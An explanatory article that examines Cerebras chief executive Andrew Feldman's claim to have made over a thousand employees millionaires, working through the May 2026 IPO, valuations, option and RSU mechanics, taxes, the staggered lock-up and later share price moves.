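# Cerebras's Employee Millionaires: The Chief Executive's Claim and the Evidence for It

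## What did the Cerebras chief executive say, and about what?

Andrew Feldman, co-founder and chief executive of Cerebras Systems, says the company has made millionaires of more than a thousand members of its team. Cerebras is a Californian company that designs computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). It held its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, in May 2026, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since. Many of its employees own shares or rights to them.

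In an interview on the YouTube channel *Sourcery with Molly O'Shea*, Feldman said of his team, "We made more than a thousand millionaires." He called it "our job as leaders, to make our guys wealthy", and advised staff to ignore daily price swings and to sell a little of their stock. *CEO of $21 billion Cerebras says it’s minted 1,000 employees into millionaires* (Burleigh, 2026) brought the claim to wide notice when the business magazine *Fortune* published it on 24 November 2026.

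Other outlets soon picked up the story, including the Indian broadcaster NDTV, in *Over 1,000 Employees Become Millionaires After AI Company Cerebras' IPO*, and the Romanian channel Antena 3, in *O companie are 1.000 de angajați milionari*. The Daily Jagran, an Indian site, wrote in *Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman Reveals How AI Chipmaker's IPO Created Over 1,000* that Feldman had "confirmed" the number, but he is its only source. All of these articles rely on the same interview.

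### An older and smaller number

The claim goes back to May, when the number was lower. Feldman appeared on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast in the week of the IPO. According to the transcript, StationLM's *Why Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman Built The World's Largest Computer Chip* (2026), he told the hosts that Cerebras had made "more than 800 millionaires" through its IPO and that his last company had made 100. The podcast 20VC published another interview with him on 26 May, and the episode page, *Cerebras CEO on the Future of Data Centres, Token Costs and Memory* (2026), lists the same figure of 800 among the topics.

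It is unclear how 800 became 1,000, partly because the second statement's date is uncertain. Burleigh wrote only that Feldman "recently said" it. Cerebras's public list of its media appearances includes one Sourcery interview, dated 13 July 2026. The list stops in mid-September, so Feldman may have given Sourcery another interview in the autumn. But if *Fortune* quoted the July interview, the statement was four months old when it became news.

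Those four months matter because the share price changed so much. Two Cerebras insiders sold stock in September at more than $200 a share, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Shares Up 4.7%*; by mid-November the price was below $100. Before tax, an employee who owned shares outright needed about 3,200 of them to be a millionaire at the first-day closing price of $311.07, about 5,400 at the IPO price of $185, and about 10,200 at the 12 November price of $97.75. Feldman named neither a price nor a date, so "more than a thousand" could describe how many people had become millionaires at some point since May, or how many were millionaires on the day he spoke. Only the second number can fall, and it does so when the share price drops, unless people have already sold or have since earned more stock.

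He also did not say whether "our team" includes former employees. The word "employees" comes from the *Fortune* headline; in the passage Burleigh quoted, Feldman spoke of "our team" and "our guys". His count could include people who left Cerebras years ago but kept their shares, since 5,000 shares were worth the same on the first day of trading whether or not the holder still worked there. A thousand millionaires among everyone who ever worked at the company is a much weaker claim than a thousand among current employees.

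The word "millionaire" is also ambiguous. It could mean someone whose Cerebras stock alone is worth a million dollars, or someone whose total net worth, including a house and savings, exceeds that amount. It could also refer to paper wealth, which is the market value of holdings before sale and tax, or to what remains after tax. In the May version, Feldman tied the claim to the IPO and made it within days of the first trade, when almost no other measure was available, so the 800 most likely refers to paper wealth at a share price of around $300.

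His remark about the earlier company, though, suggests that he uses "millionaire" somewhat loosely. If he meant SeaMicro, the server maker he sold to the chip company AMD for $334 million, making 100 people millionaires from the sale alone would have taken at least $100 million, close to a third of the price, leaving the rest for outside investors and the largest holders. That is possible, but it is easier to believe if he also counted wealth from other sources.

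### The company and its IPO

The founders of Cerebras had also worked together at SeaMicro. *Cerebras*, a case study for Stanford's business school (Leslie and Orleans, 2019), describes how Feldman kept meeting four former SeaMicro colleagues after the company's sale to AMD in 2012: Gary Lauterbach, Michael James, J.P. Fricker and Sean Lie. The five wanted to "do something big", and in March 2016 they decided to build an enormous chip.

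Chipmakers normally print many chips on a round disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut the disc up. Cerebras makes a single chip out of the whole wafer. In its IPO prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares, Cerebras (2026) says the chip has an area of 46,225 square millimetres and is 58 times larger than the leading graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that most AI systems run on.

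AI programs constantly move data between the parts of a chip that calculate and the memory that stores results, which is much faster when the data stay on the chip. Feldman explained on *Odd Lots* that GPUs rely on memory that holds a lot but responds slowly. Fast memory holds little per square millimetre, so Cerebras made its chip larger to fit more of it. The company says its machines run many AI models up to 15 times faster than leading GPU systems. Most of its business is now inference, which means running a finished model to answer users rather than training a new one.

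None of this made anyone rich for a long time. Feldman says the first chip took five years and about $500 million, and the founders write in their prospectus letter that the early systems, delivered from 2020, "struggled to find a home". Then ChatGPT changed the market, and in January 2026 Cerebras announced a contract worth more than $20 billion with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for 750 megawatts of computing capacity. A German stock-market report, *Cerebras-Aktie* (2026), attributes more than half of Cerebras's $26.1 billion order backlog to OpenAI. (In 2025 the big buyer was G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.) OpenAI also holds warrants, which are rights to buy new Cerebras shares at a set price.

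The IPO followed on 13 May 2026. Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185 each and raised $5.55 billion, of which the banks that arranged the sale kept about $130 million. The company sold all the shares itself, so none of the money went to employees, but they gained a public price for the stock they already held. Observer reported that the shares opened at $350 on 14 May and closed at $311.07, 68 per cent above the IPO price.

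### What Cerebras was worth, and when

News reports have given at least five different values for Cerebras since May, from $21.7 billion to $95 billion. Most of the differences come from how each value was calculated.

A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding, meaning all the shares that anyone owns. The 30 million sold in the IPO were only about a seventh of Cerebras's shares, and founders, investors and staff held the rest. A Bloomberg report on the first day of trading, The Straits Times' *Cerebras CEO’s stake worth US$3.2 billion after AI chipmaker’s mega listing* (2026), put the market value at roughly $67 billion, which is about 215 million shares at $311.07 each. At the IPO price of $185, those shares were worth about $39.8 billion. One day of trading therefore added some $27 billion to the company's value, although it brought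 Cerebras no new money and most of the shares had not changed hands. Employees' paper wealth rose by the same percentage.

Observer valued the company at roughly $95 billion at that same close. That figure implies about 305 million shares, so it is a "fully diluted" value, which includes shares that do not exist yet but may be issued later. Some would come from warrants, including OpenAI's, which cover more than 33 million shares. Others would come from employees' stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met. The $67 billion figure excludes shares that employees have not yet bought or received, so it omits part of what the staff owned. The $95 billion figure somewhat overstates the value of their holdings, because people with options must still pay the fixed price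 to get their shares.

The podcasts' valuations of the company are also consistent with its first two days of trading. *Odd Lots* used $64 billion, or just under $300 a share, which is close to where the stock traded on its second day. 20VC used $70 billion, which is between the first day's opening and closing values.

In *Fortune*, Burleigh put the value of Cerebras at $21.7 billion at the time of writing, and the share price roughly supports that figure. The stock closed at $97.75 on 12 November. The next day it rose about 17 per cent, a gain of nearly $4 billion according to CNA's *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026), so the company had been worth between $23 billion and $24 billion the evening before. Feldman and Lie sold shares at an average of $97.31 on 18 November, and the stock closed the month at $99.56, as MarketBeat's *Cerebras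 Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Shares Gap Up* records.

The $21.7 billion figure is a November value, although it does not match November's share prices exactly. MarketBeat's market values for the first days of December imply about 243 million shares, up from 215 million in May. Some of the increase may be the 4.5 million extra shares that the underwriting banks had the right to buy, and some may come from options, RSUs and warrants that had turned into stock. With 243 million shares, $21.7 billion means a price of about $89, a little under the known prices for the second half of November. With 215 million, it means about $101, which is close to those prices, so the figure may come from a data service that had not updated its share count.

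| Moment | Share price | Shares counted | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO price, 13 May | $185.00 | 215 million | $39.8 billion |
| First-day close, 14 May | $311.07 | 215 million | $67 billion |
| First-day close, fully diluted | $311.07 | 305 million | $95 billion |
| Close on 12 November | $97.75 | 243 million | $23.8 billion |
| *Fortune*, 24 November | $89 to $101 | 243 to 215 million | $21.7 billion |

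Some outlets that repeated the story dated the valuation to May. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 1,000 employees became millionaires after AI firm Cerebras' IPO, CEO says*, the offering valued the company at around $21.7 billion, and The Daily Jagran also gives that figure as the value at listing. NDTV and Antena 3 presented it as the current value, as Burleigh had.

The $21.7 billion figure cannot be Cerebras's valuation at its May IPO. At $185 a share, that valuation would imply only 117 million shares, little more than half of those that existed. Hindustan Times also reports, correctly, that Feldman's stake was worth about $3.2 billion after the listing. That would be 15 per cent of a $21.7 billion company, but Observer puts his holding at roughly 5.5 per cent. Private investors had bought in at a $23 billion valuation in February, so an IPO at $21.7 billion would have been a step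 down, yet hardly anyone described the biggest chip listing on record that way.

The slip affects how large Feldman's claim looks. A thousand people with exactly a million dollars each hold a billion dollars between them. That is 1.5 per cent of Cerebras's market value at the first-day close in May, but 4.6 per cent of its $21.7 billion value at late-November prices. His team would have needed to own about three times as much of the company for the claim to be true at the November prices.

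## How did employees come to own stock worth this much?

Cerebras employees got most of their stock as pay, when it had no public price and might have ended up worthless. The board granted options and restricted stock units (RSUs) under a single plan, the 2016 Equity Incentive Plan, from May 2016, a month after the company was incorporated, until the IPO. At the end of 2025, Cerebras had 28,361,707 options outstanding, with an average exercise price of $4.97, and 15,229,068 RSUs. After subtracting the exercise cost, the options alone were worth about $5.1 billion at the IPO price and $8.7 billion at the first-day close. Directors, consultants and former staff also held awards under the plan, so current employees did not own all of this.

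### From an option to a share

When the board grants an option, it sets the number of shares, a fixed price for them (the exercise price) and an expiration date up to ten years away. Under the 2016 plan, the exercise price could not be lower than the fair market value of a share on the day of the grant, so an employee could profit only if the shares later rose in value.

Before the IPO the stock had no market price, so the board estimated one with the help of outside valuers. They valued the whole business, divided that value among the different classes of stock, and took off a discount because owners of private stock cannot easily sell it. Employees' options were for common stock. Investors bought preferred stock, which entitled them to get their money back first if the company was sold at a low price. Both the discount and the investors' priority lowered the estimated value of common stock,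 and so lowered the exercise price of the options.

By 2020 investors had paid $18.24 a share for Series E preferred stock, while the options that executives received that year had an exercise price of $2.72. At the IPO each preferred share converted into one common share, so employees, who had bought in at the lower valuation, could now sell at the same price as the investors.

Employees earn their options over time after the grant, a process called vesting. Most Cerebras options vested over four years, and many of the executives' options vested in 48 equal monthly portions. People who leave lose their unvested options, and holders forfeited 648,116 options in 2025.

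The last step is exercise, when the holder pays the exercise price and receives a share. In 2025, holders exercised 4.4 million options at an average price of $3.91, for a total of about $17 million. They paid another $20.2 million in the first half of 2026, according to the second-quarter results in Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026).

### Why the RSUs vested in a block

Employees pay nothing for RSUs, but at Cerebras an RSU normally became a share only after it met two conditions. The service condition required the employee to stay, usually for four years, earning the award in portions along the way. The liquidity condition required Cerebras to go public or find a buyer. The exception came in late 2025, when Cerebras bought back stock from employees and waived the liquidity condition for 185,387 RSUs, which vested on 2 December.

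Dhiraj Mallick, the chief operating officer, for example, had an award of 325,000 RSUs with a 48-month service period that began in October 2021. He had completed that period by October 2025, but at the end of the year Cerebras still listed all 325,000 as unvested because the company had not gone public.

The liquidity condition exists for tax reasons. The US government taxes the full value of RSUs as wages on the day the shares arrive. Without a listing, an employee would owe that tax in cash while holding shares that were hard to sell. Tying delivery to a listing postpones the tax bill until there is a market for the stock.

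It also meant that someone could work at Cerebras for four years and receive no shares. This was a real possibility, since the company filed to go public in 2024 and withdrew the filing in October 2025 (Jander, 2026). *Cerebras Shares Soar in Chip IPO* also mentions a reported offer from Arm and SoftBank to buy Cerebras a few weeks before the IPO. A sale would also have met the liquidity condition, though presumably at a lower price than investors soon paid on the stock market.

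The IPO satisfied the liquidity condition for everyone, so the approximately 4.8 million RSUs that had already met the service condition vested at once. Cerebras withheld 2,249,088 of the shares for tax and delivered the other 2,550,477 to their owners. It set aside $416.1 million of the IPO proceeds to pay the tax authorities in cash, valuing each withheld share at the IPO price of $185. The actual payment was very close to that estimate. Cerebras reported $416.7 million of tax withholding for the first half of 2026, which also covers the buyback.

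In effect, Cerebras bought 2.25 million shares from its employees at $185 each and sent the money to the government. The employees seemed to have sold for too little when the stock closed its first day, because the withheld shares would then have been worth $700 million. But at the 12 November price they would have been worth only $220 million, well below what Cerebras had in effect paid.

The block was less than a third the size of the year-end RSU total. Most of the remaining RSUs belonged to people who had not yet worked long enough to earn them. Someone whose four-year award started in January 2025 had earned 16 of its 48 monthly portions by the IPO, or one third, and would lose the rest by resigning. Feldman has not said whether his thousand millionaires include people who reach a million only by counting stock they have yet to earn.

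The block also produced a large accounting charge. Cerebras recorded $386.6 million of stock compensation in the first half of 2026, up from $22.4 million a year earlier. The charge is a poor measure of what employees gained, because accountants value an award on the day it is granted. For the RSUs outstanding at the end of 2025, that value averaged $24.72, less than a seventh of the IPO price.

Employees could sell only Class A shares on Nasdaq, but shares from the 2016 plan were Class B, which carry 20 votes each instead of one. As part of the IPO, Cerebras arranged to convert about 10.8 million of the plan's shares to Class A, along with options and RSUs covering another 36.9 million. The holders gave up their extra votes for stock they could sell once it was released from the lock-up, a temporary ban on sales by insiders and employees.

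The day after pricing its IPO, Cerebras filed a reoffer prospectus, *Form S-8* (2026), which registered 6.8 million employee shares for resale. Employees had already received 5.5 million of these by exercising options or through earlier RSU settlements. The other 1.3 million would come from RSUs that the company had yet to settle.

### What 5,000 options or RSUs were worth

Suppose one employee had 5,000 vested options at the average exercise price of $4.97, and another had 5,000 RSUs that vested at the IPO. The first employee pays $24,850 to exercise the options. Cerebras withheld about 46.9 per cent of the vesting RSUs, so the second employee receives 2,655 shares. For comparison, the table shows the gain on the options after tax at the same rate.

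| Holding | At $185 | At $311.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 options, before tax | $900,150 | $1,530,500 |
| 5,000 options, after 46.9 per cent tax | $477,980 | $812,696 |
| 5,000 RSUs, before tax | $925,000 | $1,555,350 |
| 5,000 RSUs, after withholding | $491,175 | $825,891 |

Before tax, both employees' shares are worth less than a million dollars at the IPO price and well over a million at the first-day close. After tax, neither employee has a million dollars at either price. To keep a million dollars' worth of shares after tax, an employee needed about 10,200 vesting RSUs at $185, about 6,100 at $311.07, and more than 19,000 at the 12 November price of $97.75. The number of people who qualify as millionaires therefore depends heavily on whether wealth is counted before or after tax.

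The options are worth almost as much as the RSUs. Options are the riskier award when the exercise price is close to the market price, but here the exercise price is $4.97 and the share price is $185. Even at November's prices, the average option was worth about 95 per cent as much as a full share.

### How the tax differs

People with RSUs have little control over their tax. The value of the shares on delivery counts as wages, and any later change in the price is a capital gain or loss. The 46.9 per cent withholding rate is an average that reflects employees' choices, and is close to the top federal income tax rate of 37 per cent plus Californian state tax. Withholding is an advance payment, and each person settles the difference in an annual tax return.

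An employee who received 2,655 shares at the IPO paid tax as if each was worth $185, but by 12 November those shares had lost about $232,000 in value. Anyone who sells at a loss can deduct it from other capital gains, but from only $3,000 of ordinary income a year, so someone with no other gains might take decades to use it up.

For RSUs that vest after the IPO, the lock-up terms let employees sell some of the new shares on the market to cover the tax. Cerebras expected sales of up to 200,000 shares for this purpose around 24 June and up to 400,000 around 18 August.

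People with options decide when to exercise them, and the tax depends on which of two types they have. With a nonqualified stock option, the difference between the market price and the exercise price counts as wages on the day of exercise, even if the holder keeps the share. This is much like the tax on an RSU, except that the employee chooses the date.

Only employees can receive the other type, the incentive stock option. The holder owes no ordinary income tax on exercising it. If the holder then keeps the share for at least a year after exercise and two years after the grant, the whole profit is a long-term capital gain, taxed federally at up to 23.8 per cent, including a surtax on investment income. On the $900,150 gain in the example, that saves about $119,000 compared with the 37 per cent rate. California taxes capital gains like other income, so the holder saves no state tax.

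Waiting a year for the lower rate can be risky, because the gain on exercise counts towards the alternative minimum tax, a parallel federal calculation with a top rate of 28 per cent. Someone who exercised 5,000 incentive options at the first-day close and kept the shares could owe more than $400,000 in tax on a paper profit. By 12 November those shares were worth $488,750. The owner could avoid most of the bill by selling before the end of the year, but would then pay ordinary rates on any remaining profit.

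For tax purposes, the best time to exercise was years earlier, when the options were new. A new option's exercise price equalled the estimated value of the share, so an employee who exercised immediately had no gain to tax and began the one-year holding period at once. Cerebras generally allowed employees to do this even before their options vested. If they left before the shares vested, the company could buy the unvested shares back for what they had paid. To get the tax benefit on unvested shares, employees also had to file a form with the tax authorities within 30 days of exercising.

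This meant spending savings on shares in a company that was losing money and might fail. At the end of 2025, people held 772,584 shares that they had bought this way but not yet earned. Paul Auvil, a board member, owned 138,855 of them.

The employees with the most options got the tax break for incentive options on only some of them. US law limits incentive options to $100,000 of stock that first becomes exercisable in a given year, valued on the day of the grant. If a whole grant was exercisable immediately, the limit at $4.97 a share was about 20,100 options, and any beyond that were nonqualified.

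### How much the grant date mattered

The exercise price hardly affected what an option was worth at the IPO. An option at $0.98 gained $184.02 at the IPO price, and an option at $7.89 gained $177.11. But employees were likely to get fewer shares as the share value rose over the years. A company that can offer a new engineer tens of thousands of shares when each is worth a dollar can offer far fewer on the same budget when each is worth $80.

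The price investors paid for Cerebras stock rose many times over after the first outside funding round. Three venture capital firms led that round, which raised $27 million in 2016, according to Observer's *Cerebras IPO Creates Billions for CEO Andrew Feldman* (2026). Based on the share counts in its prospectus, Cerebras sold that stock for about $0.85 a share. Investors in later rounds paid $2.75, $8.95, $16.15, $18.24 and $27.74.

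In 2024 Cerebras sold preferred stock for $14.66, about half the price of the previous round, although it calls this a discounted price and estimates that the stock was worth $27.02 by September of that year. The executives' exercise prices had already fallen, from $7.89 in January 2022 to $5.02 in February 2023. Employees who joined while prices were down got options with lower exercise prices than people who had joined a year earlier.

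The stock's value recovered quickly. In February 2024 the board still valued a common share at $5.48. A year later it granted Feldman and Lie RSUs valued at $27.04 each. Revenue had almost quadrupled in 2024, and the plan to go public had probably reduced the discount applied because the shares were hard to sell.

Jander puts the company's value at $8.1 billion in September 2025, about a third of its value by February 2026 and a fifth of its value at the IPO price. Investors paid $36.23 a share in the September round and $89.02 in the next one. Shares held since before that September were worth five times the September price at the IPO, and more than eight times that price by the end of the first day of trading.

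The table shows what an award of $100,000 of common stock, at the board's valuation on each date, would later have been worth. Awards up to 2024 are options on that much stock, and later ones are RSUs. The option grant dates are approximate because they are based on the expiry dates of executives' options. All figures are before tax and assume that the whole award vests.

| Award | Value of a share at the time | Number of shares | Gain at $185 | Gain at $97.75 |
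|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options, July 2018 | $0.98 | 102,041 | $18.8 million | $9.9 million |
| Options, May 2019 | $2.40 | 41,667 | $7.6 million | $4.0 million |
| Options, January 2022 | $7.89 | 12,674 | $2.2 million | $1.1 million |
| Options, February 2024 | $5.48 | 18,248 | $3.3 million | $1.7 million |
| RSUs, February 2025 | $27.04 | 3,698 | $684,000 | $361,000 |
| RSUs, end of 2025 | $82.02 | 1,219 | $226,000 | $119,000 |

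The comparison is slightly unfair to the option holders, because an option on $100,000 of stock is worth less than the stock. Under the assumptions Cerebras used for its 2024 options, including a six-year life and 59 per cent volatility, such an option was worth a little under $60,000 on the day of the grant. Real awards also varied with job and seniority. But these details don't change the pattern. Every option award in the table is worth over a million dollars even at November's price, and neither RSU award is worth a million at the IPO price.

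Cerebras granted no options in 2025. It switched to RSUs, granting 11.2 million that year at an average value of $27.65 and about 5.3 million more between January and the IPO. An employee who joined in 2025 could still become a millionaire, but would need a bigger award, several more years of service and a share price that held up. Those who joined after the IPO could easily be disappointed, since an award sized at the first-day close had lost more than two thirds of its value by 12 November.

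This suggests that most of Feldman's millionaires probably joined before 2025. They had accepted stock with a low official value in a company whose first product had few buyers. Many people who took the same risk at other companies got nothing.

### The employee stock purchase plan

The Daily Jagran wrote that a different scheme, the company's employee stock purchase plan (ESPP), had "supported" the wealth creation. The plan lets staff buy shares through payroll deductions. NDTV also described it in its story about the millionaires but did not say that anyone had got rich from it.

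No employee can have owned shares from the plan when the price jumped at the IPO. The plan took effect on 12 May, one day before the registration of the IPO shares. Its first offering period, during which employees save through deductions to buy stock, opened on 13 May and runs until February 2027. Trading began on 14 May, before employees had time to build up deductions.

The plan could not make anyone a millionaire later either. Employees can put in 1 to 15 per cent of their base pay, but Cerebras limits each person to $25,000 of stock per calendar year, valued at the price when the offering period starts. If that price is $185, the limit is about 135 shares a year.

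Employees who buy through the plan pay 15 per cent less than the market price at the start of the offering period or on the purchase date, whichever is lower. This protects them if the price falls before they buy. At a share price of $97.75, an employee would pay about $83 a share and make roughly $2,000 on 135 shares. Even if the plan had delivered those shares at 15 per cent below the IPO price in time for the first-day close, the profit would have been about $21,000.

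### Shares reserved at the IPO price

Some employees could also buy stock in the IPO. At the company's request, the banks reserved up to 1.5 million of the 30 million shares for people management chose and for certain long-serving employees. The group could include business contacts, as well as friends and family of managers and those employees.

This was a valuable favour, because ordinary investors could not count on getting shares at $185 and the first public trade was at $350. If the chosen buyers took all 1.5 million shares, their combined paper profit was $189 million at the first-day close.

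But they had to pay full price. An employee who bought 1,000 shares needed $185,000 in cash and was $126,070 ahead by the end of the first day. Making a million dollars that day took about 7,900 shares, which cost nearly $1.5 million, so only someone who was already a millionaire or could borrow that much could have done it. At the 12 November price, an employee who had kept 1,000 shares was down $87,250, while a colleague with options at $4.97 still had a profit of more than $92 on every share.

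## When could employees sell, and at what prices?

Cerebras employees could sell 7.5 per cent of their stock on the first morning of trading, but could not sell all of it until 9 November. By then the share price had fallen to less than a third of its first-day close. An employee who sold each portion around the day it became available would have received about $186 a share on average, almost exactly the IPO price.

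### Private sales before the IPO

Some employees sold part of their stock before Cerebras was listed. Owners of private stock have to find their own buyers, and Cerebras held a right of first refusal on many of its shares, which let it buy shares that an owner wanted to sell to someone else. Cerebras disclosed in its prospectus that it had waived this right for private sales since the start of 2023, including some by executives.

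The best-documented sale is the December 2025 tender offer, in which Cerebras offered to buy stock from a group of holders at a fixed price. It bought 2,156,765 shares from employees at $36.23 each, or $78.1 million in total. Robert Komin, the chief financial officer, and Mallick each sold 27,599 shares for just under $1 million. The identical amounts suggest that Cerebras capped sales at $1 million a person, which would mean that at least 79 people took part.

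The tender offer price matched the September funding round's and probably looked reasonable so soon after the withdrawn IPO. But investors paid far more in the next round, and the stock has never closed below $81.71 since it listed in May. At any closing price since then, everyone who sold in the tender offer would have received more than twice as much before tax.

### How the lock-up worked

A lock-up protects buyers of newly listed shares from a sudden wave of sales by existing shareholders. It typically lasts 180 days and ends all at once. Cerebras's lock-up also lasted up to 180 days, but the company released the stock on 11 separate dates, according to finanzen.at's *Cerebras Shares Are Coming Out of Lockup in Waves* (2026).

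The restrictions covered nearly all the stock that existed before the IPO. Directors, executives and other holders, who together had 71.4 per cent of the stock and stock rights, signed lock-up agreements with the underwriting banks. An agreement between Cerebras and its investors covered another 4.9 per cent, and separate agreements with the company covered the remaining 23.7 per cent. Many employees were probably in this last group, because companies usually write such restrictions into their option and RSU agreements. Cerebras could not lift the restrictions ahead of schedule without the consent of Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Barclays.

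The schedule let employees sell first. Anyone who worked at Cerebras on 31 March 2026, and was not a director or senior executive, could sell 7.5 per cent of their eligible stock from 6 a.m. New York time on 14 May. They could sell another 7.5 per cent the next day if the first-day closing price was above $246.05, which was 133 per cent of the IPO price. It was well above that. If it had not been, employees would have had to wait until 25 June to sell the second portion, and by then the price was more than $90 lower.

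Under the schedule, directors, senior executives and outside holders could not sell any shares until 25 June. The outside holders included former employees who had left by the end of March, so even those who had worked there for years could not sell at May's prices. From August, everyone could sell the same percentages.

Eligible stock included options and RSUs that the holder would have earned by 9 November, but on each sale date employees could sell only what they had already earned.

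The lock-up did not apply to shares bought in the IPO or on the market afterwards. Anyone who exercised options during the lock-up could sell enough of the new shares to pay the tax.

| Release date | Employees | Directors, executives and outside holders | Shares released (up to) | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 7.5% | None | 2.5 million | $350 at the open, $311.07 at the close |
| 15 May | 7.5% | None | 2.5 million | $279.72 |
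| 25 June | None | 15% | 27.7 million | $170 to $189 |
| 14 August | 16.7% | 16.7% | 36.4 million | About $253 |
| 19 August | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.6 million | $215.69 |
| 2 September | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.6 million | $184.24 (31 August) |
| 16 September | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.6 million | $198.37 (21 September) |
| 30 September | 8.9% | 8.9% | 19.4 million | $177.65 |
| 14 October | 8.9% | 8.9% | 19.4 million | $149.09 (13 October) |
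| 28 October | 8.9% | 8.9% | 19.4 million | $109.18 (30 October) |
| 9 November | Remaining 21.5% | Remaining 21.5% | About 47 million | About $90 to $102 |

The May prices come from YCharts' *Cerebras Systems, Inc. (CBRS)* (2026), the 19 August price from Equibles' *CBRS · Cerebras Systems Inc* (2026), the month-end prices from Digrin's *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* (2026), and the 13 October price from Wilder's *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Shares Up 1.7%* (2026).

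Three of the prices are less exact. The range for 25 June comes from two executives' sales that day. The 14 August figure is an estimate worked back from the close of about $210 on 20 August, which followed four days of losses. Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras CTO Files To Sell Over $153M Stock* (2026) puts those losses at more than 17 per cent in total. The November range comes from the closing prices for 6 to 11 November in EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026).

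The lock-up was to end on the second trading day after Cerebras published its third-quarter results or 180 days after the date of the prospectus, whichever came first. Cerebras published the results on 12 November, so the 180-day limit applied.

Some of the releases were large compared with the IPO. Cerebras (2026) announced on 15 May that the banks had fully exercised their option on 4.5 million extra shares, which brought the IPO to 34.5 million shares and $6.38 billion. The 14 August release alone covered more shares than the entire IPO.

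Employees owned only a small part of the locked-up stock. If 7.5 per cent of their eligible stock came to 2.5 million shares, they had about 33 million eligible shares, or about 15 per cent of the stock in the release schedule. On the first two days they could sell up to 5 million shares, worth almost $1.5 billion at the closing prices, before tax and the cost of exercising options.

An employee whose shares were worth exactly $1 million at the first-day close could sell $75,000 worth at that price and about $67,000 more at the next day's close. The next scheduled release for employees was three months later. Selling every portion at roughly the prices in the table would have brought in about $600,000 before tax by the second week of November, an average of $186 a share. A former employee, who had no access to the May releases, would have averaged about $169.

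### Blackouts and trading plans

Employees may also have been unable to sell stock that the lock-up had released, because Cerebras made all its releases subject to its insider trading policy. US law bars people from trading on important information that the public does not have, so companies usually stop staff from trading for part of each quarter. These blackouts often begin two weeks or more before the quarter ends and last until a day or two after the company publishes its results.

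If Cerebras's trading blackouts follow the usual pattern, the autumn one began around the middle of September and lasted until at least 13 November. That would have covered the last four release dates, when 48.2 per cent of each employee's eligible stock became available. An employee who had to wait until 16 November to sell that stock, at $100.99 a share, would have averaged about $175 a share instead of $186.

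A pre-arranged selling plan avoids this problem. Under Rule 10b5-1, a US securities regulation, people can give a broker written instructions to sell, as long as they have no inside information when they adopt the plan. The instructions set the amounts, prices or dates, and the broker can carry them out during a blackout. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, while other employees must wait 30 days. An employee in the second group who adopted a plan in late August could have sold stock on the October release dates.

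Current employees were not allowed to lock in a price for stock they could not yet sell. Cerebras bans all current directors, employees, contractors and consultants from hedging, for example by buying a put option, which gains value when the share price falls. Some of its agreements with shareholders do not specifically restrict hedging, so some former employees may have been able to hedge.

### What moved the share price

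Several of the sharpest share-price moves followed the company's results. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* that Cerebras published its first results as a listed company on 23 June. The company forecast an adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, of 38 to 41 per cent for 2026, down from 47 per cent in the first quarter.

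The stock fell about 14 per cent before the market opened the next day, according to CNA's *Cerebras sinks 14% as full-year margin forecast disappoints* (2026). The loss widened to 19 per cent later that day, taking the price below $185, according to *Cerebras跌幅扩大至19% 跌破IPO发行价* (2026), a bulletin on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The margin forecast, the obvious trigger, doesn't fully explain the fall, because analysts had expected an even lower margin of about 30 per cent. By the end of June the stock was back at $221.

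The November results instead lifted the stock, which jumped on 13 November but gave up much of the gain the next trading day. Cerebras raised its forecast for 2026 adjusted revenue to between $940 million and $960 million, and reported an adjusted profit of $29.8 million when analysts had expected a loss of $38.4 million, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares surge as forecast raise, surprise profit ease AI spending worries* (2026). The adjusted profit excluded employees' stock pay, among other costs. Under standard accounting rules, Cerebras lost $161.2 million, according to the German article *Cerebras Aktienanalyse* (2026).

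News about OpenAI, which accounts for most of Cerebras's order backlog, also moved the stock. On 30 September the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI would run the "Ultrafast" mode of its GPT-6.1 Sol model on Nvidia chips instead of Cerebras hardware. Cerebras shares fell nearly 20 per cent that week and closed at $166.43 on 2 October, according to a CNBC story carried by Formosa Deportiva, *Cerebras stock hits post-IPO low, tumbling 20% for the week* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then called Cerebras "a close partner", and the price rose almost 3 per cent in after-hours trading.

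The price moved even faster in December. On 1 December Cerebras announced a multi-year partnership with Nvidia, and *Cerebras-Aktie* reported a double-digit rise. By 3 December the stock had reached $128.03, more than a third above its 27 November close.

The stock fell to $105.36 the next day. *Cerebras Aktie verliert fast 14 Prozent* (2026) linked the fall to a wider sell-off in AI stocks and to a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter, and noted that Cerebras had announced nothing. The stock still ended the week up 11.8 per cent, according to finanzen.at's *Why Cerebras Systems Stock Surged This Week* (2026).

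MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Shares Down 17.7% After Insider Selling* linked the same fall to sales by insiders. Those sales are unlikely to be the main cause, because they took place on 1 December and the price rose before it fell.

The longest decline, from 2 October to 5 November, is the hardest to explain. The price halved, from $166.43 to a record low close of $81.71. finanzen.at's *Why Cerebras Systems Stock Is Plummeting Today* (2026) attributed a fall of about 12 per cent on 2 November to tempered expectations. Other chip stocks were also falling, and by 11 November Nvidia's shares were about 29 per cent below their October peak. A weak market probably explains some of Cerebras's decline, though Cerebras lost far more than Nvidia.

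### Did the lock-up releases push the price down?

Many commentators blamed the share releases for falls in Cerebras's stock price. Benzinga's *Cerebras Stock Falls as 19.4 Million-Share Unlock Hits* (2026) did so on 30 September, but the SemiAnalysis report came out the same day, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the release from that of the report.

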